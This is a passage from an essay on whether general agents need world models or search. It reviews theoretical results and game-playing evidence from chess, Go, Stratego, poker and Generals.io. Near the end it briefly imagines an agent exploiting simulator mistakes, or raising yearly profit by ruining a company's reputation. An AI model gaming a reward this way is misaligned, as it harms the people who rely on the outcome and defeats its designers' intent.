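- One of its predictors must be exactly right about the returns it will get. Researchers call this having a grain of truth. It is a hard condition to meet because AIQI's returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictors, so the correct predictor has to take its own influence into account. Kim and Lee show that this is possible with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.
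- AIQI has unlimited time and computing power. The theorem says that it will eventually do well, but not how long that will take.

AIQI may also contain a world model. One of its predictors could simulate the environment, add up the rewards and report only the total. If its predictions were accurate, AIQI would give that predictor more weight. So the proof shows that a designer doesn't have to supply a world model or require the agent to learn one, but not that the successful predictor works without one.

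### What AIQI misses

Kim and Lee also describe a situation in which AIQI does worse than AIXI. In a simplified version, each round of a game consists of ten button presses. Pressing button 1 every time earns a reward of 1. Starting with button 1 but later pressing any other button earns 0, and starting with any other button earns 0.3.

AIQI has to learn this game by watching someone else play. After starting with button 1, this player completes the sequence only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with button 1 leads to an average reward of 0.15 and starting with any other button leads to 0.3, so it avoids button 1. Its predictions are correct, but only for the player it watched. AIXI learns how rewards depend on the buttons, so it can work out that it should press button 1 every time, even if the player rarely does.

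When AIQI plays for itself, its predictions adjust as its play improves, so it eventually avoids this trap. But the example shows that AIQI, unlike an agent with a world model, can't evaluate a strategy that nobody has used, because its predictions apply only to the behaviour that produced its data.

An earlier agent called Self-AIXI falls between the two. It learns models of its environment and its own behaviour, then estimates each action's value by simulating itself in the environment. Kim and Lee classify it as model-based but say that it doesn't plan, because it predicts what it would do later instead of searching for the best action. Whether an agent has a world model is therefore a separate question from whether it plans, even for idealised agents.

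### Why the theorems are compatible

The first theorem is about agents with many goals, whereas AIQI has only one. The observer in the lever example learned P by changing the robot's goal and watching how its choices changed. AIQI's reward never changes, so AIQI may never need the information required to pursue a different one. If two corridors both lead to a reward of 5, AIQI can predict its return perfectly without knowing which corridor it will end up in.

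AIQI could have many goals if its observations included instructions and its reward depended on carrying them out. With the instruction "have the hatch open at the next step" and a reward of 1 for success, predicting the return accurately would mean predicting P. AIQI would then contain the lever's probability, although no part of it was designed to predict what levers do. (The first theorem wouldn't apply to it exactly, because AIQI discounts later rewards and the theorem's goals have no deadlines.)

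The two papers also use "model" in different senses. Kim and Lee conclude that an agent doesn't need an explicit world model to be optimal, while Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently versatile agent must have at least an implicit one. An agent with only an implicit model could fit both conclusions.

### Is there a "model-free path"?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "model-free".

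The theorem rules out a model-free general agent only if "model-free" means that the weights contain no predictive information. A general agent can still be model-free in its training. The theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, including one trained by Q-learning or policy gradients, and shows only that such training must have put predictive information into the policy, as model-free training did in the Sokoban network. The agent's architecture can also be model-free, because the theorem doesn't require a separate component for prediction.

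The theorem only partly supports another claim by Richens and colleagues, that it removes a key motivation for model-free methods because nobody can avoid the difficulty of learning a model. The theorem requires a model of every transition because its goals can mention any state. A model-free agent with a narrower range of goals can still save effort by learning only what helps it achieve them, as Millidge described.

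The theorem does limit what any training method can achieve. The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible one, which chooses as if it knew all the true probabilities. Where nobody can learn those probabilities accurately, as with what a company's competitors will do over ten years, no agent can reliably come close to that standard on every kind of long task. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

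Existing agents may not be general in this sense. A system that does well at most of the tasks people give it may fail completely at others, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about it. The theorem is therefore consistent with cases like a network that gives good taxi directions even though the street map implied by its choices is incoherent.

The theorem also doesn't show what the agent computes when it acts. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The information doesn't have to be in any one place either, though they hope developers will be able to extract it to make agents safer. A participant in an online discussion described an agent that repeatedly samples many possible models of the world, scores each against the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly to suit the ones that fit. It never stores a best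 model, but its plan ends up much the same as if it had.

A vast lookup table that listed the best action for every combination of goal and possible history would also pass the test. An observer could recover P from the table's entries about the lever, just as with the robot, even though the table makes no predictions or comparisons. Whoever filled it in would have needed to know P, and the entries would preserve that knowledge.

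Nobody could build this table. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are more than 10¹²⁰ goals that offer two alternatives of depth 2, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A full world model of the same environment needs only 2,000 probabilities. Any practical agent therefore has to work out its answers from something much smaller than the table, but the theorem doesn't show whether the agent has to search to do so.

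## What search can compute that a fixed reaction cannot

AI researchers argued over a similar table in the late 1980s. Marcel Schoppers had proposed "universal plans", which store an action for every situation a robot could meet. The robot reads its sensors, finds the matching entry and acts, without planning on the spot. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied that such a plan would usually be far too big to build, even when compressed.

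### Too many plans

Suppose a robot has n sensors, each on or off, and every combination of readings can occur. That makes 2ⁿ situations. If the robot only has to decide whether to act in each one, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans.

Ginsberg considered compressing a plan into a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate, and each connection can come from any gate or sensor. So with g gates and one final output, there are at most

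16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

different circuits. Each circuit carries out only one plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have one. For that, g has to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. By this formula, a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 15 billion for 40 sensors and 7 × 10²⁷ for 100.

Chess and Go also have too many positions to list in a table. The computer scientist John Tromp calculated that Go has about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and estimates that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴. A machine that filled in a billion billion entries a second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to finish the table for chess.

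But the counting argument applies to planners too. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so no planner of a reasonable size can carry out most of these plans either. Ginsberg saw this problem and answered that people evidently solve planning problems by working out what to do, and that a machine could copy their methods, partly because the world behaves predictably. But a predictable world might also make compact reactions possible, and his critics took up this point.

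His claim was also narrower than his title suggests. He accepted that an agent could store responses to every reasonably likely situation, and he thought approximate plans were fine for playing a video game. His objection was that an agent with only stored responses can't do better by thinking longer.

### A robot with 152 gates

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Almost all the plans counted are lists of responses with no pattern. The plans a robot needs have a lot of structure, so they can be much smaller.

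Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can stand in 362,880 orders, and he thought a universal plan would need to specify what to do in more situations than that. Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that can copy any stack of blocks. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ configurations. It acts correctly in all of them, and its central circuit has 152 gates.

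Blockhead uses markers to keep track of a few places in the scene. One marks the block to copy next, another marks a spare block with the same letter, and a third marks the top of any pile on the spare block. Blockhead moves the pile onto the table one block at a time, adds the spare block to the new stack and goes on to the next letter. These steps work whichever blocks are in the pile, so Blockhead doesn't need a separate response for each arrangement.

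The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which handles much of the task. It can find a block with a given letter on request, and it reads directly from the simulation instead of from an image. But the visual system's size doesn't grow with the number of configurations, so Blockhead is still a good answer to the fruitcake example.

Chapman acknowledged that people have to make and use plans for many tasks, and he wrote that designs like his are good at getting about in the world but bad at solving problems. Blockhead, for instance, doesn't look for the shortest way to rearrange the blocks, which is a much harder problem than rearranging them in any number of moves.

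### Small or fast, but not both

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the work of solving it grows with its size. If the work for n blocks grows like n² or n³, it is polynomial, and computers can often handle large cases. If the work doubles with every extra block, it is exponential, and even modest cases become impractical to solve.

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom cite a result by Bart Selman about stacking blocks. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, then for some block-stacking goals, no universal plan of polynomial size that runs in polynomial time can always find the shortest solution. Under the same assumption, Jonsson and Backstrom prove that for some planning problems, no such plan can reliably reach the goal at all.

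The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. For example, a caterer has 50 ingredients and must decide whether to use each one, without reversing any decision. Each guest has three wishes, such as mushrooms, no garlic or cheese, and is satisfied if at least one is met. Checking whether a finished menu satisfies everyone is easy, but there are about 10¹⁵ possible menus, and no known method solves every puzzle of this kind in polynomial time.

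If the caterer had a quick rule that always gave a safe next decision, following it 50 times would quickly solve any puzzle that had a solution. Jonsson and Backstrom could therefore show that such a rule is very unlikely to exist in a compact form.

The difficulty disappears if either requirement is dropped. With unlimited storage, an agent can quickly look up the answer in an enormous table, and with unlimited time, it can run a small search program before every action and take the first step of the solution. The search program fits in a computer but takes exponential time in the worst case, so search doesn't remove the difficulty. Its advantage is that the agent does the work only for situations it meets and can spend longer on the hard ones.

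General planning is probably harder still. Jonsson and Backstrom note that it is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. For chess on boards of any size, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without relying on a conjecture, that no program can work out who will win from every position in less than exponential time. This is true whether or not the program searches.

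These results concern the worst cases of problems that can grow without limit. Ordinary chess always has 64 squares, so they don't strictly apply to it. A superhuman agent also only has to play better than people, not perfectly, in the positions that come up, and those may have plenty of structure for it to learn. Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any compact reactive policy is perfect at planning in general, but it doesn't establish how good one can be.

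### What a transformer can compute at once

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, while the number of gates can grow polynomially with input length. A gate in these circuits can check whether at least a set number of its inputs are on.

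The proof assumes the network stores numbers with limited precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit for networks with far more precision than anyone would use in practice.

Merrill and Sabharwal argue that the limit results from parallelism. A transformer works on all parts of its input at the same time, which makes it practical to train on a huge scale, but its fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of sequential steps.

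Following five cups as someone swaps them around is a problem of this kind. The result of each swap depends on where the previous ones left the cups. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't do this for swap lists of every length. If they are right, any given transformer that has to answer immediately will fail once the list is long enough.

A chain of thought makes the task easy because the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. More generally, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit with T gates if it can write roughly T tokens before answering.

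According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a transformer whose chain of thought can run to a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of these results, reports that a chain of thought with no length limit can carry out any computation. In the proofs, the model writes down each step of an imaginary computer, including what it stores and where it moves on its memory tape, and uses this text to work out the computer's current state and next step.

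A model can also get more steps without writing text, by running the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results showing that this can be at least as powerful as a chain of thought for the same number of rounds. The Sokoban network described earlier similarly gained from extra rounds of computation.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. A problem that takes exponential time still needs an exponentially long chain of thought. The extra steps also needn't involve planning, since a model that follows the cups never compares possible futures. The results are therefore a good argument that a general agent must sometimes compute for a long time before it answers, but a weaker argument that it must search.

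### Simple rules, complicated values

The fielder running to catch a ball has a policy much simpler than the physics of the ball. In other tasks, a model can be much easier to store than a good policy.

The caterer's puzzle is an extreme case. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) turns the same logic puzzle into a reinforcement learning task. A moderately sized network with a fixed number of layers can represent the rules of the task but, under standard assumptions, cannot represent the best policy or its value function. Even a planner that knows the rules has to solve the puzzle, which may take an enormous amount of time.

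A task can have simple rules but a value function that is hard to compute. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a task that amounts to a row of lamps. Each action flips two of the lamps, and the agent gets a reward when they are all off. It can succeed only if the number of lit lamps is even. Small circuits with a fixed number of layers and only "and", "or" and "not" gates cannot tell even from odd, so they cannot compute the value function.

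But the agent doesn't need to know whether the number is even, because it can keep switching off two lit lamps at a time. Feng and Zhong also found a class of tasks with simple policies and complicated value functions. In cases like these, the complicated value function is a problem for Q-learning, but not necessarily for policy-gradient methods.

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) presents a very simple task in which both the value function and the policy are complicated. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written as a string of binary digits. Each step deletes the first digit, and the agent gets a reward of about 1 if that digit was a 1. The agent can also give up a little reward to change the digit that will reach the front H steps later. The best policy is to do this whenever that digit is a 0.

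On a graph, the rule for the next state has at most three straight pieces for each action. The best policy switches back and forth so often that it has 2^(H+1) pieces, or 2,048 when H is 10. Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy earning 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. To represent such a policy, a network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide.

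Planning reduces the size of the value function the agent needs. Each extra step of look-ahead halves the number of pieces required, so planning five steps ahead divides that number by 32. But a simple planner does this by trying every sequence of actions, which takes 32 times as long.

The difficulty also depends on how the state is encoded. If the agent received the binary digits as separate inputs, it would only have to read one of them, which a tiny network could do. The task is hard because the agent receives a single number and would have to extract a distant digit from it.

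Dong and colleagues trained a value network by Q-learning on a similar, randomly generated task. Even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million attempts at the task, the network didn't come close to the best reward. Planning three steps ahead with a learned model was enough to reach it. However, the best policy for this task had only 765 pieces, and the network was large enough to represent a value function that would produce that policy, so the failure was probably due at least partly to training.

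It isn't clear how common such tasks are. Of 1,000 tasks that the researchers generated at random, 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. Four steps of planning substantially improved the performance of a simulated humanoid robot, but did little for simpler robots. But when Dong and colleagues looked at a range of more realistic tasks, they found that in all of them a large enough network could represent a value function that matched the best known performance. Planning sped up learning in those tasks, but it no longer helped once the model-free agent had trained long enough.

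### Exchanging training for search

Search and learning can each reduce the need for the other. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.8 billion ways to play the next six moves. If a trained network picks out three promising moves in each position, only 729 remain.

The network may leave out the right move. If its three choices include the best move 95% of the time, independently at each position, they include all six moves of the best line only 74% of the time. AlphaZero reduces this risk by giving a bonus to rarely visited moves.

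Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. On the 9 by 9 board, he then varied how many positions the agents could examine before each move, from 1 to 512.

With each tenfold increase in training computation, an agent could play equally well using about 1/15 of the computation per game. This trade-off held until the search examined only one position, at which point the agent no longer looked ahead.

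The result surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to require much less computation than training. He attributes the difference to the fact that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

The experiment shows that in a small game, a reaction can do work that search would otherwise do. But these networks learned from games played with search, so we can't conclude that model-free training would do equally well.

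The computing needed to train a perfect player rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that continued, a 19 by 19 board would need about 280 million times as much computing as a 9 by 9 board. Beating people doesn't require perfect play, but the trend suggests that training moves the computing a hard game requires to before play begins, without removing it.

### Look-ahead as a Newton step

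Looking a few steps ahead can improve an agent more than the small reduction in value-function error would suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that each level of look-ahead reduces this error only as much as one sweep of value iteration. With a discount factor of 0.99, six levels therefore leave 94% of the error.

Bertsekas (2024) explains in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* why the resulting policy can still be very good. The best possible values solve the Bellman equation. When an agent compares its actions by looking one step ahead, the values of its new policy equal the result of one step of Newton's method on that equation. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent line at the current guess, then solves the easier problem. Near the solution, the error after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the error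 before it, so starting with one tenth of the error leaves about one hundredth as much after the step.

Bertsekas illustrates this with a control problem. In a simple version, a vehicle is x metres off course, and the agent chooses a correction u, which changes the distance to x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², which penalises both being off course and making large corrections. The best policy has a total penalty of 1.618x².

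The agent doesn't know this and estimates the future cost as K times the square of the distance. Looking one step ahead, it picks the correction that minimises

x² + u² + K(x + u)²

which is −Kx / (1 + K). The policy's actual total cost, divided by x², depends on the agent's estimate:

| Estimate K | Cost with one-step look-ahead | Cost with two-step look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 1.667 |
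| 0.5 | 2.000 | 1.625 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.619 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 1.618 |
| 10 | 1.842 | 1.622 |

An estimate of 1 is 38% too low, but the resulting policy does only 3% worse than the best one. With an estimate of 0, an agent that looks one step ahead finds no benefit in correcting its course, so it stays off course forever. Looking two steps ahead is enough to make it correct its course.

The second step of look-ahead improves the estimate, from 0 to 1 in this example, and the Newton step then starts from the improved estimate. Deeper look-ahead repeats the slow improvement that the survey describes, but it doesn't add Newton steps, because only the choice of the first action provides one.

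Bertsekas concludes that this step affects the quality of the final policy more than training does, and he cites AlphaZero, which plays much better with search than its network does alone. But the starting point still matters, as the infinite cost in the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the agent has an accurate model and finds the best action over its whole look-ahead. Finding that action in chess or Go would mean examining every line, so AlphaZero uses its trained network to decide which lines to skip.

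## Evidence from chess, Go, poker and other strategy games

Game-playing programs make it easy to measure what search adds. Researchers can switch off a program's search, have it play the move its network ranks highest, and see how much worse it does.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played only Go. DeepMind (2017) reported that the program learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

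The AlphaGo Zero paper compares players by Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with Monte Carlo tree search and 3,055 with its network alone. With a gap of 2,130 points, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 211,000 games against the full system. The exact figure means little, because nobody played that many games and Elo ratings link such distant players only through others of intermediate strength, but in practice the network would never win.

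The network alone still played at roughly professional level. Based on the ratings, it would be expected to win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan (rated 3,144), the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, but only 2% against the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Adding search took the program far beyond any human.

### The same comparison in chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each playing in three ways. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the ones for Go.

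| Program | Network's first choice | Best-rated next position | 400 rounds of MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the middle column, the program looks one move ahead by trying each legal move and picking the one that leads to the position its value network rates highest. Search greatly improved both programs. But Leela, looking only one move ahead, came within 52 points of AlphaZero using a full search, so a better network can make up for a lot of search, as Jones also found in Hex.

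Search adds more playing strength when the network is weaker and the search is longer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose network is rated 1,658 by itself and 3,251 with 100,000 rounds of search per move, which take under five seconds on a gaming graphics card. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 9,600 against the full program. Longer searches bring diminishing returns, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

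### A chess network trained to do without search

AlphaZero's network is designed to guide a search, so testing it with the search switched off may understate how well a network could play alone. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

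The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The transformer's rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

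Some of the transformer's failures come from having no plan. In a winning position, many moves can have an estimated chance of winning close to 100%, so the estimates give it little basis for choosing the one that finishes the game. It may start on a checkmate in five moves, switch to a different one on the next move, and eventually fail to win. It also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, because its input doesn't include earlier moves.

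Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for repeated positions to the player that reached a rating of 2,895. They also gave it some help from Stockfish, an engine that searches, in positions it was already winning. Stockfish confirmed that the top five moves were all winning and chose among them.

The transformer is a very successful case of amortisation. It solved 95.4% of its test puzzles, and fewer than 2% of their starting positions were in the training data, so it did much more than memorise. But it would score only about 9% against the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would match Stockfish. Because all those labels came from search, the transformer's success, like that of Jones's Hex networks, doesn't show that model-free training would do equally well.

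### The strongest searchless network

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger network with 191 million parameters, trained on games that Leela played against itself using search. Its design better suits the geometry of the chessboard. It is rated 2,374 when it plays its first choice and 2,466 when it looks one move ahead, compared with 2,299 for the 2024 transformer. Playing its first choice also takes less than 2% of the transformer's computation.

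Monroe and colleagues also put the network into the full Leela engine, where it added over 100 points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to improve this network beyond what it had learned by imitating search. They trained it by self-play without search, using a policy gradient to reward wins. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, though some of that gain may be luck because they tried many settings.

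They also measured how often the original network could carry out a forced checkmate, getting every move right:

| Moves to checkmate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles are harder partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. But the network finds even the first move of a checkmate in five only about 75% of the time when that move leads to an ordinary checkmate in four. An exhaustive search five moves deep would always find it. The network may well look ahead internally, as earlier experiments on Leela suggest, but it does so less reliably when the checkmate is further away.

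Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. The evidence from games against people comes from online blitz and one five-game exhibition, which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports as a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2,100. Nobody has tested the networks at the slower speeds of serious tournaments. This matters because people have little time to calculate in blitz, so they too rely mostly on learned reactions.

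### Does planning help more in training or in play?

MuZero searches with a learned model during both training and play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. During training, search can provide the targets that the policy learns to match. It can also choose the agent's actions, which determine the situations the agent learns from.

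They set the score of an untrained agent at 0% and that of the full MuZero at 100%. The median results were:

| Use of search | Score |
|---|---|
| None, with only one step of look-ahead to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To provide training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Using search in either way during training closed much of the gap, even though the finished agent acted without it. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning is most useful for learning. They also found that planning two steps ahead during training was often enough, even in Go.

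Bertsekas concluded nearly the opposite, that look-ahead during play matters more than training. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A good reaction in an Atari game earns its points whatever anyone else does. In full-sized Go, a strong opponent looks for a reply that refutes a plausible move, so small mistakes do a lot of damage. Bertsekas also assumed an accurate model, whereas MuZero has to learn its model. Hamrick and colleagues compared agents with one another, so a score of 68.5% in their table doesn't measure how well an agent would do against people.

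### High-level play from model-free training

Several programs have reached a high level through model-free training, without searching during play. One of them, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI said the program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years over ten months, which is about 500 million games if each lasts 45 minutes. OpenAI Five received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen, and the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

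AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, an excellent but not superhuman result. It first learned to imitate nearly a million human games, then trained against a league of other agents, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses. DeepMind said that each agent in an early version had played up to 200 years of StarCraft.

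Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, point out that OpenAI Five learned without human games, but people designed rewards for its intermediate achievements, and it trained partly against its own past versions. They wanted to know whether an agent could do without such help.

In Generals.io, two players build up armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the squares near their own territory. Straka and colleagues trained a transformer with a policy gradient for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against the current version of itself, and its only reward was for winning or losing. Over two months on the game's public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the two highest-rated human players, 189–67 and 32–18.

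This is the clearest example of a superhuman strategy player that was trained with model-free methods and has no built-in search. People still gave it some help by including in its input a record of what it has seen, such as the enemy base once spotted, and a history of the opponent's army and land. Players also have only half a second per turn, which favours a program that reacts quickly over a person who might want to plan.

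The network may also contain part of a world model. Straka and colleagues found a component whose activity follows the likely position of the enemy base. After the armies meet but before the base is visible, this component points to the right block of nine squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers did not test whether the network uses this information to choose its moves.

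### Stratego without search

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepMind's DeepNash learned it by model-free self-play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that DeepNash doesn't use search because existing search methods couldn't handle so many possible arrangements of hidden pieces. The paper claims that DeepNash was the first AI to learn a complex board game to human-expert level without search.

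DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third there. But *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most serious players had left the site by then and that DeepNash's opponents were far below the top human level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. It had trained on about 5.5 billion games, at an estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million.

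### Search with hidden information

Hidden information makes search harder because a move's value depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If a poker player raises only with strong hands, opponents will fold to every raise, and the strong hands will win little. A program therefore has to plan for the hands it might have held as well as the one it holds.

In Texas hold'em, a player's two private cards can form only 1,326 combinations, so a program can consider them all. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used this in Libratus, which beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in 2017, and in Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Each program computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then searched during play for a better one for the current situation. Pluribus's rough strategy took less than $150 of computing,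 partly because search would fill in the details during play.

Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, far too many for this method. Sokota and colleagues found another way to search, and used it in a program called Ataraxos. It first learns by model-free self-play, much as DeepNash did. It then trains a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program does the following:

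- It samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
- For each candidate move, it simulates up to 40 turns of play, using its own policy for both sides.
- It estimates how good the resulting positions are, and shifts its policy for the current move towards the candidates that did best.

Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Its training took 163 million games and cost less than 8,000 dollars.

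Search accounted for only part of this success. It raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which gives the searching version an expected score of 67% against the policy alone. Scoring 85% against Niemeijer corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, so the policy alone might have been rated nearly 180 points above him. This is a rough guess, because Elo is not very reliable for Stratego and 20 games is a small sample.

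Better evidence comes from Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The policy first played without search because the network that guesses hidden pieces wasn't ready. It won 50-game matches against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. It beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, narrowly, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. The version with search later beat him with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study the policy's style.

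Search can also make a player worse. Ataraxos normally has a penalty that keeps its final choice close to what its policy would have played. Without that penalty, its rating fell to 1,733, well below that of the policy alone. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks in the network that simulates the opponent, which real opponents don't share. Planners tend to exploit their model's mistakes, and this happens here even though the program has the exact rules, because it still has to predict another player.

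When researchers handle this problem well, more search usually helps. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) introduced Obscuro, a superhuman program for a form of chess in which players can't see most of their opponent's pieces. With 1/8 of a second per move, Obscuro scored 56.4% against a version with 1/16 of a second, and with 16 seconds it scored 52.3% against a version with 8.

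### What strategy outside games would need

All the model-free players had a fast simulator. The one for Generals.io can play 42.8 million turns a second on a single graphics processor when the moves are random. The agent's games average about 730 turns, so that speed equals about 59,000 games a second. Sokota and colleagues say their methods could work for many practical problems where people can build fast and accurate simulators.

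Nobody has such a simulator for running a company or conducting a war. It would have to predict how customers, rivals and governments respond to almost anything the agent might try, which would make it a world model. An agent could learn inside it by a model-free method, but the process as a whole would depend on the model. The agent would learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, just as a planner would, because those mistakes would affect its reward.

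Without a simulator, an agent has to learn from real trials. If each trial were one year of running a company, a million companies taking part at once would need 163 years to match the number of games Ataraxos played. These agents also began by playing more or less at random, which wastes only electricity in a game but would make most of the early company trials disasters.

A game also has a clear winner, but that may not be enough for an agent to learn from at first. Two random players of Generals.io hardly ever capture each other's base, so the agent would get almost no useful reward. Straka and colleagues solved this by placing the bases two to six squares apart at first and moving them further apart as the agent improved. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a ten-year business strategy. People could reward intermediate results such as yearly profit, but an agent might raise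 this year's profit by ruining the company's reputation, and someone would have to decide in advance how much that damage matters.

Self-play also works best when one player's gain is the other's loss. To do well against copies of itself in such a game, an agent must defend against its own best tactics. In a negotiation or an alliance, copies of an agent might settle on conventions that no person follows, so practicing with copies could prepare the agent poorly for dealing with people.

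These difficulties also apply to systems that plan. AlphaZero needed 44 million games to train its networks and a perfect simulator to search with. Outside games, a planner has an advantage only if it can get a good enough model some other way, such as from records of what people have tried. Human strategists must rely on something like this, because they take part in too few wars to learn from their own experience alone.

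## Mathematics and programming: what a model-free path requires

The lack of a simulator matters much less in mathematics and programming. With little computation, a computer can check a million answers against an answer key or run a million programs through a set of tests. Mathematics and programming are also two of the three fields in which the LessWrong commenter challenged others to explain how an agent could become superhuman without planning.

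### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

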